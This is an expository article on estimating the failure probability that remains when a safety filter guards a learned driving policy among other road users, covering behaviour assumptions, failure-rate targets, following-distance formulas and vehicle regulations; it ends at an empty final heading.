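# Estimating the failure probability that remains when a safety filter guards a learned control policy among unpredictable agents

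## What a safety filter does and where failures can still come from

A safety filter is a program that checks each action a moving machine's controller is about to take and changes the action if it could lead to a failure such as a collision. Engineers fit these filters to cars, aircraft, drones and walking robots. The controller is often a learned control policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the machine observes to its next action and is trained on recorded data or by trial and error. A filter can come with a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee holds only under certain conditions. Some of these conditions concern people and machines that the filter does not control, such as other drivers, who do not always behave as its designers assumed. Some probability of failure therefore remains even with the filter running. This residual failure probability is meaningful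 only per unit of exposure, such as an hour, a mile or a ten-second window.

### Why testing the policy is not enough

Learned policies can fail without warning. In *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, Borquez and Fisac (2026) trained a simulated racing policy on five tracks with gentle left-hand corners, then ran it on three tracks with corners of up to 135 degrees, including right turns, which were absent from training. It crashed in 45 of 60 laps. A policy's output doesn't show which actions are bad, since a steering command that leads into a wall looks like any other. Designers who use reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) can penalise unsafe actions during training, but this doesn't guarantee that the trained agent will never choose one (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*).

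Demonstrating safety on open roads through testing alone would take an impractical amount of driving, because nobody can list every situation in advance and the dangerous ones are rare. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that it would take hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate a failure rate of the kind the industry commonly requires. Commercial aviation works with a probability of 10⁻⁹, about one event in a billion flight hours, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022). Such testing would also cover only one version of the policy. After retraining, the old test record is weaker evidence about the new version.

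The designers of a safety filter only have to show that it catches the actions that would end in a crash, not that the policy drives well.

### Monitor, fallback, intervention

In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) divide every filter into three parts. A monitor checks whether the proposed action is safe. A fallback policy is a trusted behaviour held in reserve, such as braking to a stop. An intervention rule determines what the machine does when the proposed action fails the check. The machine may switch to the fallback or take the acceptable action closest to the one proposed.

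The parts of a safety filter are easy to see in the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which guards a human pilot. Its monitor projects a recovery manoeuvre forward and compares the resulting path with a map of the terrain. The fallback is that same manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a pull-up. The intervention rule switches to the fallback when the projected path meets the ground (plus a buffer) and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the terrain. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues write that the system recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

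The guarantee rests on an argument that repeats at every control cycle. Suppose that the fallback, started now, would keep the machine safe. When the policy proposes an action, the monitor computes whether the fallback would still work after it. If so, the filter allows the action; otherwise it applies the fallback, which we supposed would work, or another action that passes the check. Either way, the fallback still works at the end of the cycle, so the argument applies again to the next one. Hsu and colleagues prove on this basis that a machine starting from a state that passes the check stays safe for all time, whatever policy the filter guards. The fallback may never run, because the filter only has to keep it available.

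Several fields developed this idea separately, so it has several names. Runtime assurance is the engineering practice of guarding an unverified controller with a monitor and a trusted backup. The Simplex architecture, from the 1990s, introduced the pattern of an unverified controller, a certified fallback and a switch between them, according to *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026). Hobbs and colleagues treat Simplex as one category of runtime assurance, alongside filters that adjust the action gradually. Reinforcement-learning researchers call the filter a "shield". In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) placed a shield either before the learner, where it supplies a list of safe actions, or after it, where it corrects unsafe ones. They computed the shield on a simplified model with finitely many states.

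Researchers use the terms "safety filter" and "runtime assurance" differently. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) reserves "safety filter" for the minimal adjustment of an action and "runtime assurance" for the switch to a backup, while Hobbs and colleagues consider runtime assurance a safety filter. The difference matters little for estimating a failure probability.

### A state can be free of collision and already lost

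Control engineers define "safe" in terms of states. A state is a list of numbers that describes a machine and its surroundings well enough to predict what happens next. For a car driving at a wall, its distance from the wall and its speed are enough. The failure set contains the states that count as failure. In this example, those are the states in which the car has reached the wall.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't touched anything, so its state is outside the failure set, but no driver could prevent a crash. If the car brakes at 5 m/s², the figure Hess and colleagues use in their own obstacle example, it needs v²/(2 × 5) metres to stop from a speed of v m/s, or about 200 metres from 100 miles per hour. To stop within two feet, it could be going no faster than about 2.5 m/s, the speed of a slow jog.

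The safe set contains the states from which some available behaviour keeps the system out of the failure set forever. For the car and the wall, these are the states with v² ≤ 2bd and d > 0, where b is the braking and d the distance. A filter has to act at the edge of the safe set, because waiting until the edge of the failure set is too late. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which must slow down long before the edge, when no sensor could yet register anything abnormal.

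Much of the work of building a filter goes into finding a safe set large enough to leave the policy room to do its job. Finding some safe set is easy. A parked robot that never moves stays in one, though Hsu and colleagues note that customers may not be satisfied with it.

### Other agents as a disturbance

A wall stays where it is, and other drivers do not. The usual way to bring them into the mathematics is to write

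x′ = f(x, u, d)

where x is the present state, u the action of the ego vehicle (the machine under the filter's control), x′ the next state, and d a disturbance. The disturbance collects whatever the ego vehicle neither chooses nor can predict exactly: gusts of wind, worn motors, errors in the model, and the actions of other agents.

For example, suppose a learned policy drives a car, the ego vehicle, behind another car on a straight road, both at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The state consists of the gap and the two speeds, and the disturbance is the lead car's braking. The failure set contains the states in which the gap has closed to zero. The fallback brakes at 5 m/s² until the ego vehicle stops. Its brakes take effect half a second after the lead car starts to slow, so the ego vehicle travels 10 metres at 20 m/s and another 40 metres while braking.

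Whether a gap is safe now depends on how hard the lead car might brake. If it could stop instantly, the ego vehicle would need the full 50 metres. If it never brakes harder than 5 m/s², it also travels 40 metres before it stops, and a gap just over 10 metres is enough. If it may brake at 8 m/s², it could stop within 25 metres, and the gap has to exceed 25 metres. The three cases differ only in the behaviour assumption, which is the stated limit or probability distribution on what other agents will do.

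If the filter assumes a limit on disturbances, it can offer a robust guarantee that no failure occurs for any sequence of disturbances within that limit. If it assumes a distribution, such as an estimate of how often and how hard lead cars brake, it can offer a probabilistic guarantee that the chance of failure is at most some δ. Könighofer and colleagues add that an event with a small fixed chance at every step will eventually happen, so designers usually state a probabilistic guarantee over a finite window. The length of the window matters when comparing figures. A bound of one in a million per ten-second window allows a failure probability of up to about 3.6 in ten thousand per hour, since an hour contains 360 such windows.

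Researchers disagree about whether probabilistic guarantees suit traffic. Hsu and colleagues find them fitting for a robot vacuum cleaner but worry about using them on the road, where a statistical assessment can miss extreme events because they are so unlikely. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone. If nearby aircraft behave "highly irregularly", no filter can rule out a collision, and a low risk may have to be acceptable. Both concerns are reasonable. A filter that allows for everything other agents could physically do makes the robot too cautious to get on with its task, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Hsu and colleagues describe prototype cars that took the off-ramp because they could not find a merge they could prove safe. In practice, designers assume a narrower limit on what other agents will do, which some agents can exceed.

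The behaviour assumption is part of the operational design domain, the set of conditions for which engineers designed the system. These include the types of road, the weather, the time of day, the condition of the vehicle and the behaviour of those around it. The filter's guarantee holds only inside this domain, though the filter keeps running outside it and may well prevent a crash. Borquez and Fisac note that a deployed system generally cannot detect when it has left the domain.

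### Adding up the ways to fail

Fix a unit of exposure, say one hour of following other cars. Let F be the event that a failure occurs in that hour, A the event that others keep to the behaviour assumption throughout, and W the event that the filter works as specified throughout. An hour with a failure is either one in which A and W both held, or one in which A held and W did not, or one in which A did not hold. The probabilities of these cases add up to P(F). Counting every hour in which the filter departs from its specification, whether or not a crash follows, can only raise the total, so

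**P(F) ≤ P(F and A and W) + P(not W) + P(F and not A)**

The inequality holds even when the events are not independent, for example when heavy rain blinds a sensor and causes erratic driving in the same hour.

P(F and A and W) is the probability that the cars touch even though the lead car stays within its limit and the filter works as its designers specified. A filter's proof applies only to this term. A robust guarantee makes the term zero, and a probabilistic guarantee keeps it at or below δ for the window that the guarantee covers.

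P(not W) covers the filter's own faults. *Physical AI* (2026) says that, besides correct mathematics, a filter needs fresh estimates of the state with justified error bounds, corrective actions that the machine can carry out, and a fallback for when the computation fails. *Towards Safe World Models* warns that a filter can fail together with the policy if both use the same corrupted camera stream. An inaccurate model of the vehicle also counts as a filter fault. Borquez and Fisac tested this by making their simulated track more slippery than the filter assumed. With a permissive filter, which let the car's clearance shrink by up to 55 percent per step, the car had never crashed on the normal surface but now crashed in 10 of 60 laps. With a cautious filter, which had a limit of 8 percent, it did not crash at all. P(not W) can therefore overstate the danger considerably, since the filter's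 model was wrong in all 60 laps but even the permissive filter allowed only 10 crashes. But engineers can estimate P(not W) from fault rates without working out what each fault would lead to.

P(F and not A) is the probability that some agent breaks the behaviour assumption and a failure occurs in the same hour. Suppose the filter allows for braking of up to 5 m/s² and the lead car brakes at 8 m/s². If the gap is 10 metres, the cars collide about two seconds later at a closing speed of roughly 8 m/s. If it is 30 metres, they do not collide. The filter enforces only the 10 metres, and any extra distance comes from how the learned policy drives. The policy therefore affects this probability, even though the proof does not depend on it. Hess and colleagues describe two ways safety analyses handle disturbances beyond the specification: engineers exclude them as outside the operational design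 domain, or show that they are sufficiently rare. Exclusion is a legitimate way to state what a proof covers, but it does not prevent any collisions.

Suppose, for illustration, that a robust proof sets P(F and A and W) at zero, that the filter departs from its specification once in a million hours, and that a lead car brakes harder than assumed once in a thousand hours, with contact in one case out of a hundred. The bound is then 0 + 0.000001 + 0.00001, or 11 failures per million hours, and ten of the eleven come from the lead car braking harder than the proof assumes. A more elegant proof under the same assumption would not lower the bound. Allowing for braking of 8 m/s² would lower it, but would require a 25-metre gap.

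## Stating which failure is ruled out, and at what rate

The 11 failures per million hours in the earlier example included every contact between the two cars. A designer could count something narrower, such as contacts that the ego vehicle caused, and report a lower figure for the same driving. The designer therefore has to define the event F before anyone estimates its probability. No filter can rule out every collision, although "any collision" is the obvious definition of F.

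### Why no filter can promise "never in a collision"

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, illustrate the problem in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* with a car surrounded by other cars. They call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any future time. The surrounded car has no such action, because it cannot escape if another car swerves at it. Such positions arise on any highway with more than two lanes, so the car could avoid them only by staying in the parking lot.

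When failure means collision, roboticists call any state outside the safe set an inevitable collision state, a term from Fraichard and Asama's *Inevitable collision states* (2004). Both the safe set and these states depend on what engineers assume other drivers will do. The boxed-in car can avoid a collision if its neighbours hold their lanes, but may be unable to if one of them is about to swerve.

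Assuming the worst about that future doesn't solve the problem. In *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments*, Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi (2012) consider an object when only its top speed is known. The places it could reach form a disc whose radius grows at that speed. A car capable of 30 m/s could be anywhere within 300 metres after ten seconds. Eventually the disc covers the whole map, every state counts as an inevitable collision state, and the concept no longer separates good actions from bad ones. Some earlier proofs avoided this by assuming that the robot's top speed is a multiple of everyone else's, or that obstacles first appear beyond a certain distance. Bouraine and colleagues point out that such conditions rarely hold in practice.

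Fraichard, in an article for the magazine *ERCIM News*, sums up the alternative as "Better guarantee less than guarantee nothing."

### Stopping before contact

The weakest of the usual replacements is passive safety, which Maček, Vasquez and colleagues (2009) defined in *Towards Safe Vehicle Navigation in Dynamic Urban Scenarios*. It guarantees that the ego vehicle will be at rest if a collision occurs. A state is passively safe if at least one braking manoeuvre from it stays free of collision until the vehicle has stopped. The filter therefore has to predict other agents only until the vehicle has stopped, which takes 4.5 seconds in the earlier example (half a second of delay, then four seconds of braking from 20 m/s).

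Under passive safety, a speeding car that hits the stopped ego vehicle is not a failure, because Bouraine and colleagues define a robot at rest as always in a safe state, even while something is colliding with it. They also show that if every moving object were passively safe, no collisions would happen, since a collision needs at least one moving party and that party would have broken the rule. On a real road, one careless driver is enough to make that assumption false.

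A passively safe vehicle can also stop where others cannot avoid hitting it. Maček and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that drives onto a railway track because it would have time to stop before a train arrived. The train, which needs far longer to brake, then hits it. They therefore defined a stronger claim, passive friendly safety, which requires that if a collision occurs, the ego vehicle is at rest and the other party could have stopped in time.

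This costs space. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) worked out how much in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*. Let v be the robot's speed, b its braking, ε the longest delay before it can react, and V the top speed of any obstacle. If the robot does not accelerate during the delay, their conditions on the distance d reduce to

- for obstacles that never move: d > v²/(2b) + εv
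- for passive safety: d > v²/(2b) + εv + V(ε + v/b)
- for passive friendly safety: d > v²/(2b) + εv + V(ε + v/b) + V²/(2b′) + τV

Here b′ is the obstacle's minimum braking capability and τ is its longest reaction time. The term V(ε + v/b) is how far the obstacle can travel while the robot stops, and the last two terms are the distance the obstacle needs to react and stop.

With the figures from the earlier example (20 m/s, braking of 5 m/s², half a second of delay), the first condition requires 50 metres. If obstacles can also move at 20 m/s, passive safety requires 140 metres. If their drivers need up to a second to react and can brake at 5 m/s², passive friendly safety requires 200 metres. The ego vehicle needed only 10 metres behind the lead car, on the assumption that the lead car would do nothing worse than brake at 5 m/s². Mitsch and colleagues allow an obstacle to change direction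 instantly and head straight for the robot, as long as its speed stays below V. This much weaker assumption would require impractically large gaps on a motorway.

Within the model used by Mitsch and colleagues, the result is very strong. They proved each condition sufficient with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that mix computer decisions with continuous motion. The limits are symbolic, so the theorems hold for any values of b, V and the rest. The robot must start from a state that meets the condition (a standstill is enough for passive safety), drive forward along arcs, and react within ε. A filter can also use the conditions to monitor another planner. For passive friendly safety, they also proved that once the robot has stopped, the obstacle can stop short of it. If the obstacle's driver doesn't do so, they blame the driver and still count the robot as safe.

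If a speeding car had room to stop but hit the stationary ego vehicle anyway, the collision is not a failure of passive friendly safety. A car going faster than V may not have had room to stop. If it didn't, the collision is a failure by Maček and colleagues' definition. The other driver broke the theorem's behaviour assumption, so the collision doesn't contradict the theorem and belongs in the term P(F and not A).

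### Collisions that the ego vehicle caused

Mitsch and colleagues proved a fourth property, passive orientation safety, which explicitly assigns responsibility for collisions. The robot is responsible only for obstacles that its sensors cover, and it must always be able to stop within the area it has seen. If an obstacle from outside that area hits the robot, the obstacle is at fault, even if the robot was moving. They intend this property for structured places such as roads with lanes, where a robot that had to stop for everything close behind it would make no progress.

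Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues base their whole claim on fault. They want a car that is never part of the cause of an accident and can compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, defines "reasonable" through explicit rules, such as a minimum following distance. As with passive safety, there would be no accidents if everyone followed the rules.

But "cause" is hard to define. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that the common rule, which blames the rear car for a rear-end collision, has exceptions. In their example, two cars are going slowly uphill when the front one rolls backwards into the car behind, and most people would blame the front car. Similarly, when a speeding car hits a stopped one, the stopped car would normally not be blamed, but it might be if it had just cut in recklessly.

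The choice of event can change the reported figure a great deal. In the earlier example, ten of the eleven failures came from lead cars that braked harder than the filter allowed for. Passive safety counts these because the ego vehicle is still moving at contact. A fault-based claim could exclude all ten, because the ego vehicle kept the agreed gap and braked on time, which puts the lead driver at fault. The total would then fall from 11 to 1, although the cars would collide just as often. A fault-based claim is a sensible way to judge a design or settle liability, but a passenger wants to know about all collisions, so the claim should come with a figure for those as well.

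### Where the target rates come from

The best-known target is aviation's 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which the International Federation of Airworthiness traces to accident statistics. About a tenth of accidents involved aircraft systems, or four per ten million hours. The objective for all systems together became fewer than one such accident per ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. A typical large aircraft was assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each was allowed 10⁻⁹ per hour.

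The target concerns the aircraft's own equipment. The current US guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), exempts some equipment from the rule that ties permitted probability to severity. Cabin evacuation equipment is exempt because too many different things can lead to an evacuation to determine their probabilities. The FAA asks for particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. It is hard to put a number on the behaviour of other drivers for much the same reason.

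Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the probability of a fatal accident at 10⁻⁶ per hour of human driving in the United States. They propose 10⁻⁹ for automated cars, arguing that society is unlikely to tolerate machines causing deaths at anything like the human rate. They based the thousandfold reduction on a judgement about public opinion, inspired by figures for airbags and by aviation standards. Applied to a whole car, 10⁻⁹ is a hundred times stricter than the 10⁻⁷ that aviation set for all of an aircraft's systems together. The human figure is a round number from 2017, so a claim that automated cars are safer than today's human drivers would need a current one.

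### Converting between exposures

If the probability of failure is p in each ten-second window, the probability of at least one failure in an hour, which has 360 windows, is at most 360p. This holds whether or not the windows are independent, provided the guarantee covers every window. Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021) used this kind of conversion in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* to show how weak the published guarantees were. Almost all of the work they surveyed used thresholds of 0.001 or higher per guarantee, and for some methods the lowest they could find was 0.05. They argue for thresholds of 10⁻⁸ or lower.

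| Probability per ten-second window | Expected failures per hour | Average time between failures | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 18 | 200 seconds | Lowest threshold found for some methods |
| 0.001 | 0.36 | 2.8 hours | Lowest threshold found for any method |
| 10⁻⁸ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 280,000 hours | Upper limit proposed by Cheng and colleagues |
| 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours | Fatal accidents, human drivers, 2017 figure |
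| 2.8 × 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion hours | Target proposed by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues |

A guarantee of 99.9 percent safety over each 10-second window permits one failure every 2.8 hours on average. If the windows are independent, the chance of at least one failure in an hour is about 30 percent. At the other end of the table, a billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous driving.

### What a bare number can hide

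The table compares rates for different events. Cheng and colleagues' limit of 10⁻⁸ per window comes to 3.6 failures per million hours. That would be a demanding limit on collisions of any kind, but as a limit on deaths it would allow more than three times the human rate in the row below. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues are not entirely consistent about which event they mean. Their human figure covers fatal accidents in general, but at one point they describe the 10⁻⁹ target as the probability that the automated car makes an unsafe decision that leads to a death. A car could meet that target and still be in many fatal accidents that other drivers caused.

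The unit of exposure can also make a system look safer than it is. For a car travelling at 30 miles per hour, a rate of 10⁻⁶ fatal accidents per hour means one in 30 million miles. A parking shuttle with the same hourly rate that travels at 3 miles per hour has one in 3 million miles, which is ten times the car's rate per mile. The measured rate also depends on the kind of driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that a developer can accumulate miles on empty roads, where nothing tests the car's decisions. Suppose a car fails at 10⁻⁷ per hour on empty roads and 10⁻⁵ per hour in traffic. If its developer spends 90 percent of the testing hours on empty roads, the measured rate will tend towards 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Customers who spend half their driving time in traffic will face a rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

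The human benchmark must be specified with the same care. In comments on draft rules for automated vehicles, the European Transport Safety Council asked for recent accident data from the area and service in question. It objected to judging automated valet parking by decades-old national averages over different types of vehicle. Presumably few people die in car parks, where vehicles move at walking pace, so a target based on all roads would be very lax there. France's transport directorate has taken a step in this direction by giving urban public transport outside the Paris region its own category in its reference accident rates (DGITM, 2022).

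Finally, a rate estimated from driving needs a confidence level. Suppose a car's true rate of fatal accidents is 10⁻⁶ per hour and its developer tests it for a million hours. The chance of seeing no fatal accident is (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so this result wouldn't show that the rate is below 10⁻⁶. At 95 percent confidence, it rules out only rates above about 3 × 10⁻⁶, since a car with that rate would have a 5 percent chance of the same result.

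## Stating what other agents are assumed to do

The bound on P(F) includes the event A that other agents keep to the behaviour assumption, so the designer has to state exactly which behaviour the assumption allows. The designer chooses a set U of actions that another agent might take at any moment, such as every acceleration between −8 and 2 m/s² within its own lane. The filter then computes the agent's reachable set R(t), every place the agent could occupy at time t if all its actions came from U. A plan for the ego vehicle passes the check if the vehicle stays clear of R(t) until it has stopped.

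If U grows, so does R(t), and fewer plans pass. But A also becomes more probable, because agents leave a large set less often than a small one. Designers balance these effects very differently. Some allow for all physically possible behavior, while others rely on promises that agents make to each other.

### Anything physically possible

The most cautious U contains every action that the other agent's tyres, engine and brakes allow. The assumption that the agent's actions stay within U fails only if the designer underestimates the vehicle's capabilities, or if something besides its own tyres and brakes changes its motion, such as a collision with a stationary truck.

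If the filter assumes that other cars may make any physically possible manoeuvre, the ego vehicle can hardly move in traffic. Suppose a car is driving 1.5 metres to its side in the next lane. If tyres allow a sideways acceleration of 8 m/s², that car could close the gap in √(2 × 1.5/8), or about 0.6 seconds. An ego vehicle that takes half a second to respond would have about a tenth of a second left to get out of the way. The filter would therefore have to forbid driving next to another car and passing oncoming traffic on an ordinary two-lane road.

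*Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the freezing robot problem in crowds. Once a crowd is dense enough, a planner that predicts each pedestrian separately finds every path forward unsafe, so the robot stands still or makes needless detours. Better prediction doesn't solve this, because when people are walking shoulder to shoulder, there is no gap to aim for, even if the robot knows exactly where each of them would walk. People get through crowds because others make room, and a planner that leaves this out will be too cautious.

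Regulators also treat too much caution as a fault. European Union rules require fully automated vehicles to adapt to surrounding traffic, for example by not disrupting its flow. New UN rules are to forbid "unreasonable disruption". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises guidance that the UK proposed in April 2026 on what that means. An automated car could still join from an on-ramp, slow for traffic lights or wait to turn across traffic, even though others would have to adjust their speed.

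### Anything physically possible and lawful

A designer can shrink U by removing actions that break traffic rules. In *Using Online Verification to Prevent Autonomous Vehicles from Causing Accidents* (2020), Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff call the resulting claim legal safety, meaning that the ego vehicle never causes an accident, whatever legal actions other road users take. For example, a car in the next lane is still assumed to be able to brake or accelerate hard, but not to cross a solid line. Its reachable set therefore stays within its own lane, and the ego vehicle can drive next to it.

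"Online" means that the software computes these sets during the drive, for the car's current situation. It checks each intended trajectory against them and keeps a verified fallback trajectory ready. Pek and colleagues tested the method on critical urban situations recorded in real traffic. The car executed only safe trajectories, even when the planner ignored other road users. This is good evidence that the check doesn't depend on the planner's quality, but it doesn't show how often drivers break the law.

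Removing unlawful actions from the predictions narrows them a great deal for lanes and right of way, but it hardly shortens following distances, because a driver may lawfully brake as hard as possible in an emergency. It also excludes common behavior such as speeding. The software can drop a rule for a particular driver after seeing that driver break it, and then predict a larger reachable set for that car. This works for a car that has been speeding for a while, but it comes too late when a car runs a red light directly in front of the ego vehicle.

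### Reasonably foreseeable behaviour

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Mobileye's fault-based model, draws its assumptions about other road users from tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that human drivers can't plan for the extreme worst case, so they rely on reasonable assumptions about how badly others might behave. The model defines "reasonable" numerically, and its simplest rule is that a driver must not hit the car in front.

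Let the ego vehicle drive at speed v behind a car with speed v_f. The formula needs four more quantities:

- ρ, the ego vehicle's response time
- a, the most it might accelerate during that time
- b, the least it will brake afterwards
- B, the most the front car will brake

In the worst case, the front car starts braking at B just as the ego vehicle is accelerating at a. During the response time, the ego vehicle covers vρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v + aρ. It then needs (v + aρ)²/(2b) to stop. The front car stops within v_f²/(2B). The gap has to exceed the difference:

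**d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)**

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s. The ego vehicle takes 0.5 s to respond, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² or less. In the worst case, the ego vehicle covers 10.25 metres while responding and another 55.1 metres while braking from 21 m/s, and the front car covers 25 metres. The required gap is therefore about 40.4 metres, or about two seconds of driving. The gap in the earlier example was only 25 metres, with the same braking by the front car, because the ego vehicle braked at 5 m/s² and did not accelerate first.

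The formula compares only where the two cars stop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues justify this by assuming that b is smaller than B. Once the two speeds are equal, the front car slows faster than the ego vehicle, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped and is smallest at the start or at the end. The argument fails if the ego vehicle brakes harder than the front car. With b = 8, B = 4 and no acceleration, the formula gives a safe distance of zero at 20 m/s, but the ego vehicle closes in by a metre before its brakes take effect and slow it to the front car's speed. Koopman, Osyk and Weast extended the formula to cover collisions midway through braking in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019).

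When the gap becomes too small, the ego vehicle may accelerate by at most a during the response time, and must then brake by at least b until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it is already stopped, it must not start moving while the gap is too small. The proof that it never hits the front car uses induction, like the proof for safety filters in general. Each dangerous period ends without a collision, and the next one starts from a safe gap.

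The limit on the front car's braking largely determines how much traffic a road can carry. The table uses the other values from the example and applies to cars that are all 4.5 metres long and drive at 20 m/s with exactly the required gap.

| Assumption about the front car | Gap required | Cars per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|
| It could stop instantly | 65.4 m | 1,030 |
| It brakes at 8 m/s² at most | 40.4 m | 1,600 |
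| It brakes at 5 m/s² at most | 25.4 m | 2,410 |

Assuming that the car ahead can stop instantly, rather than brake at no more than 8 m/s², would reduce the lane's capacity by more than a third. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this assumption because the ego vehicle would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, which would prevent normal traffic flow.

### When the front car stops dead

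Suppose the ego vehicle is keeping its 40.4-metre gap when the front car hits a stationary truck and stops almost instantly. No brakes could stop a car that quickly, so the front car's behaviour is outside U and the proof no longer applies. The ego vehicle would have needed a gap of 65.4 metres to be safe.

Whether the ego vehicle hits the wreck depends on how hard it brakes. After the response time, it is travelling at 21 m/s and has 30.1 metres left. If it brakes at 4 m/s², the value in the proof, it hits the wreck at about 14 m/s (51 km/h). If it brakes at 8 m/s², it stops about 2.6 metres short. To avoid the wreck it must brake at about 7.3 m/s², which good brakes can manage on a dry road but probably not on a wet one.

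If another driver breaks the assumption, the proof no longer applies, but a crash is not certain. The proof used a pessimistic figure for the ego vehicle's braking, so the vehicle may have enough braking in reserve to avoid a crash. An estimate of P(F and not A) can include this reserve, but only with evidence about the brakes and the road at the moments when other drivers misbehave. Rain, for instance, could both make violations more frequent and shrink the reserve.

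### Who decides what is foreseeable

The ego vehicle cannot know how good the front car's brakes are, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the limits. The engineering standard IEEE 2846 (IEEE, 2022) partly meets this need by listing a minimum set of assumptions about other road users that developers have to consider in given scenarios. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) illustrates the problem with a pedestrian beside the road who could physically jump in front of a car at any moment, and raises the question of whether a human driver would allow for that.

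IEEE 2846 does not cover errors in perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the whole system. It also leaves developers to find values for the limits, so two developers can consider the same list of assumptions and arrive at quite different gaps, as the rows for 5 and 8 m/s² show. IEEE 3321, a companion document from 2024, describes IEEE's approaches to finding and validating these values for different performance targets. Some developers estimate them from recorded traffic. IEEE has also approved an amendment to the main standard, 2846a-2025.

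The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) is much more specific. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads without pedestrians or cyclists, and forbids them to cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". (In May 2026 the UK proposed rewording this rule but keeping the phrase, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026).) The system must avoid hitting a car ahead even if that car brakes as hard as it can. At 60 km/h, it must keep a gap of at least 26.7 metres. The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety formula gives 25.7 metres at that speed with the braking values from the example, if the ego vehicle doesn't accelerate while responding.

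The system's duty to avoid a collision is narrower for cut-ins. It must avoid a car that moves into its lane only if the time to collision, at the moment of intrusion, exceeds v_rel/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds, where v_rel is the difference in speed. Multiplying by v_rel gives the equivalent distance, which is 0.35 seconds of travel at the closing speed plus the distance closed while braking at 6 m/s². If the ego vehicle is doing 20 m/s and the other car 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or 11.8 metres, so the system has no duty to avoid a car that cuts in at 11 metres. The clause also applies only if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds and the car holds its speed, so it doesn't cover a driver who cuts in at 15 metres and then brakes.

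The United Nations regulation uses a simulated "competent and careful" human driver to separate preventable collisions from unpreventable ones. In one of its two models, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 19 metres. The regulation acknowledges that an automated system may be able to prevent some collisions that this driver could not. It also requires the system to keep working outside the listed conditions, so the ego vehicle must still brake when another car cuts in too close.

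Foreseeable behaviour can include unlawful behaviour. Before the system changes lanes, it has to consider cars that may be approaching from beyond the range of its rear sensors. Under the regulation, designers must assume that such a car is exceeding the speed limit by 30 km/h, up to a maximum of 160 km/h. A filter that allowed only for lawful behaviour would leave out this car.

Newer rules contain fewer numbers. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026. One of them, draft Regulation No. 185, counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months of 30 July 2026, according to the United Nations (2026). The draft of a parallel text for countries without government type approval required that the system's driving "shall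 not cause a collision". The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that this draft set no quantitative performance requirements. Instead, manufacturers submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe both drafts as relying more on safety cases, company processes and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests.

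The competent and careful driver remains a benchmark, but a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers explain how they determine and apply it, with no approach presumed better than another. This suits systems that drive in many kinds of traffic. However, because the regulation alone would not specify what a given car is designed to assume about a cut-in, that information would have to come from the manufacturer.

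Regulators can require more at low speeds. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires automated valet parking, at no more than 30 km/h, to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in the direction of driving, including those that cut in or cross. This requirement does not contain the word "foreseeable". Meeting it can mean driving very slowly. If a child could appear two metres ahead from between parked cars, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² can go no faster than about 9 km/h. That speed is practical in car parks but would not be on main roads.

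### Assume-guarantee contracts

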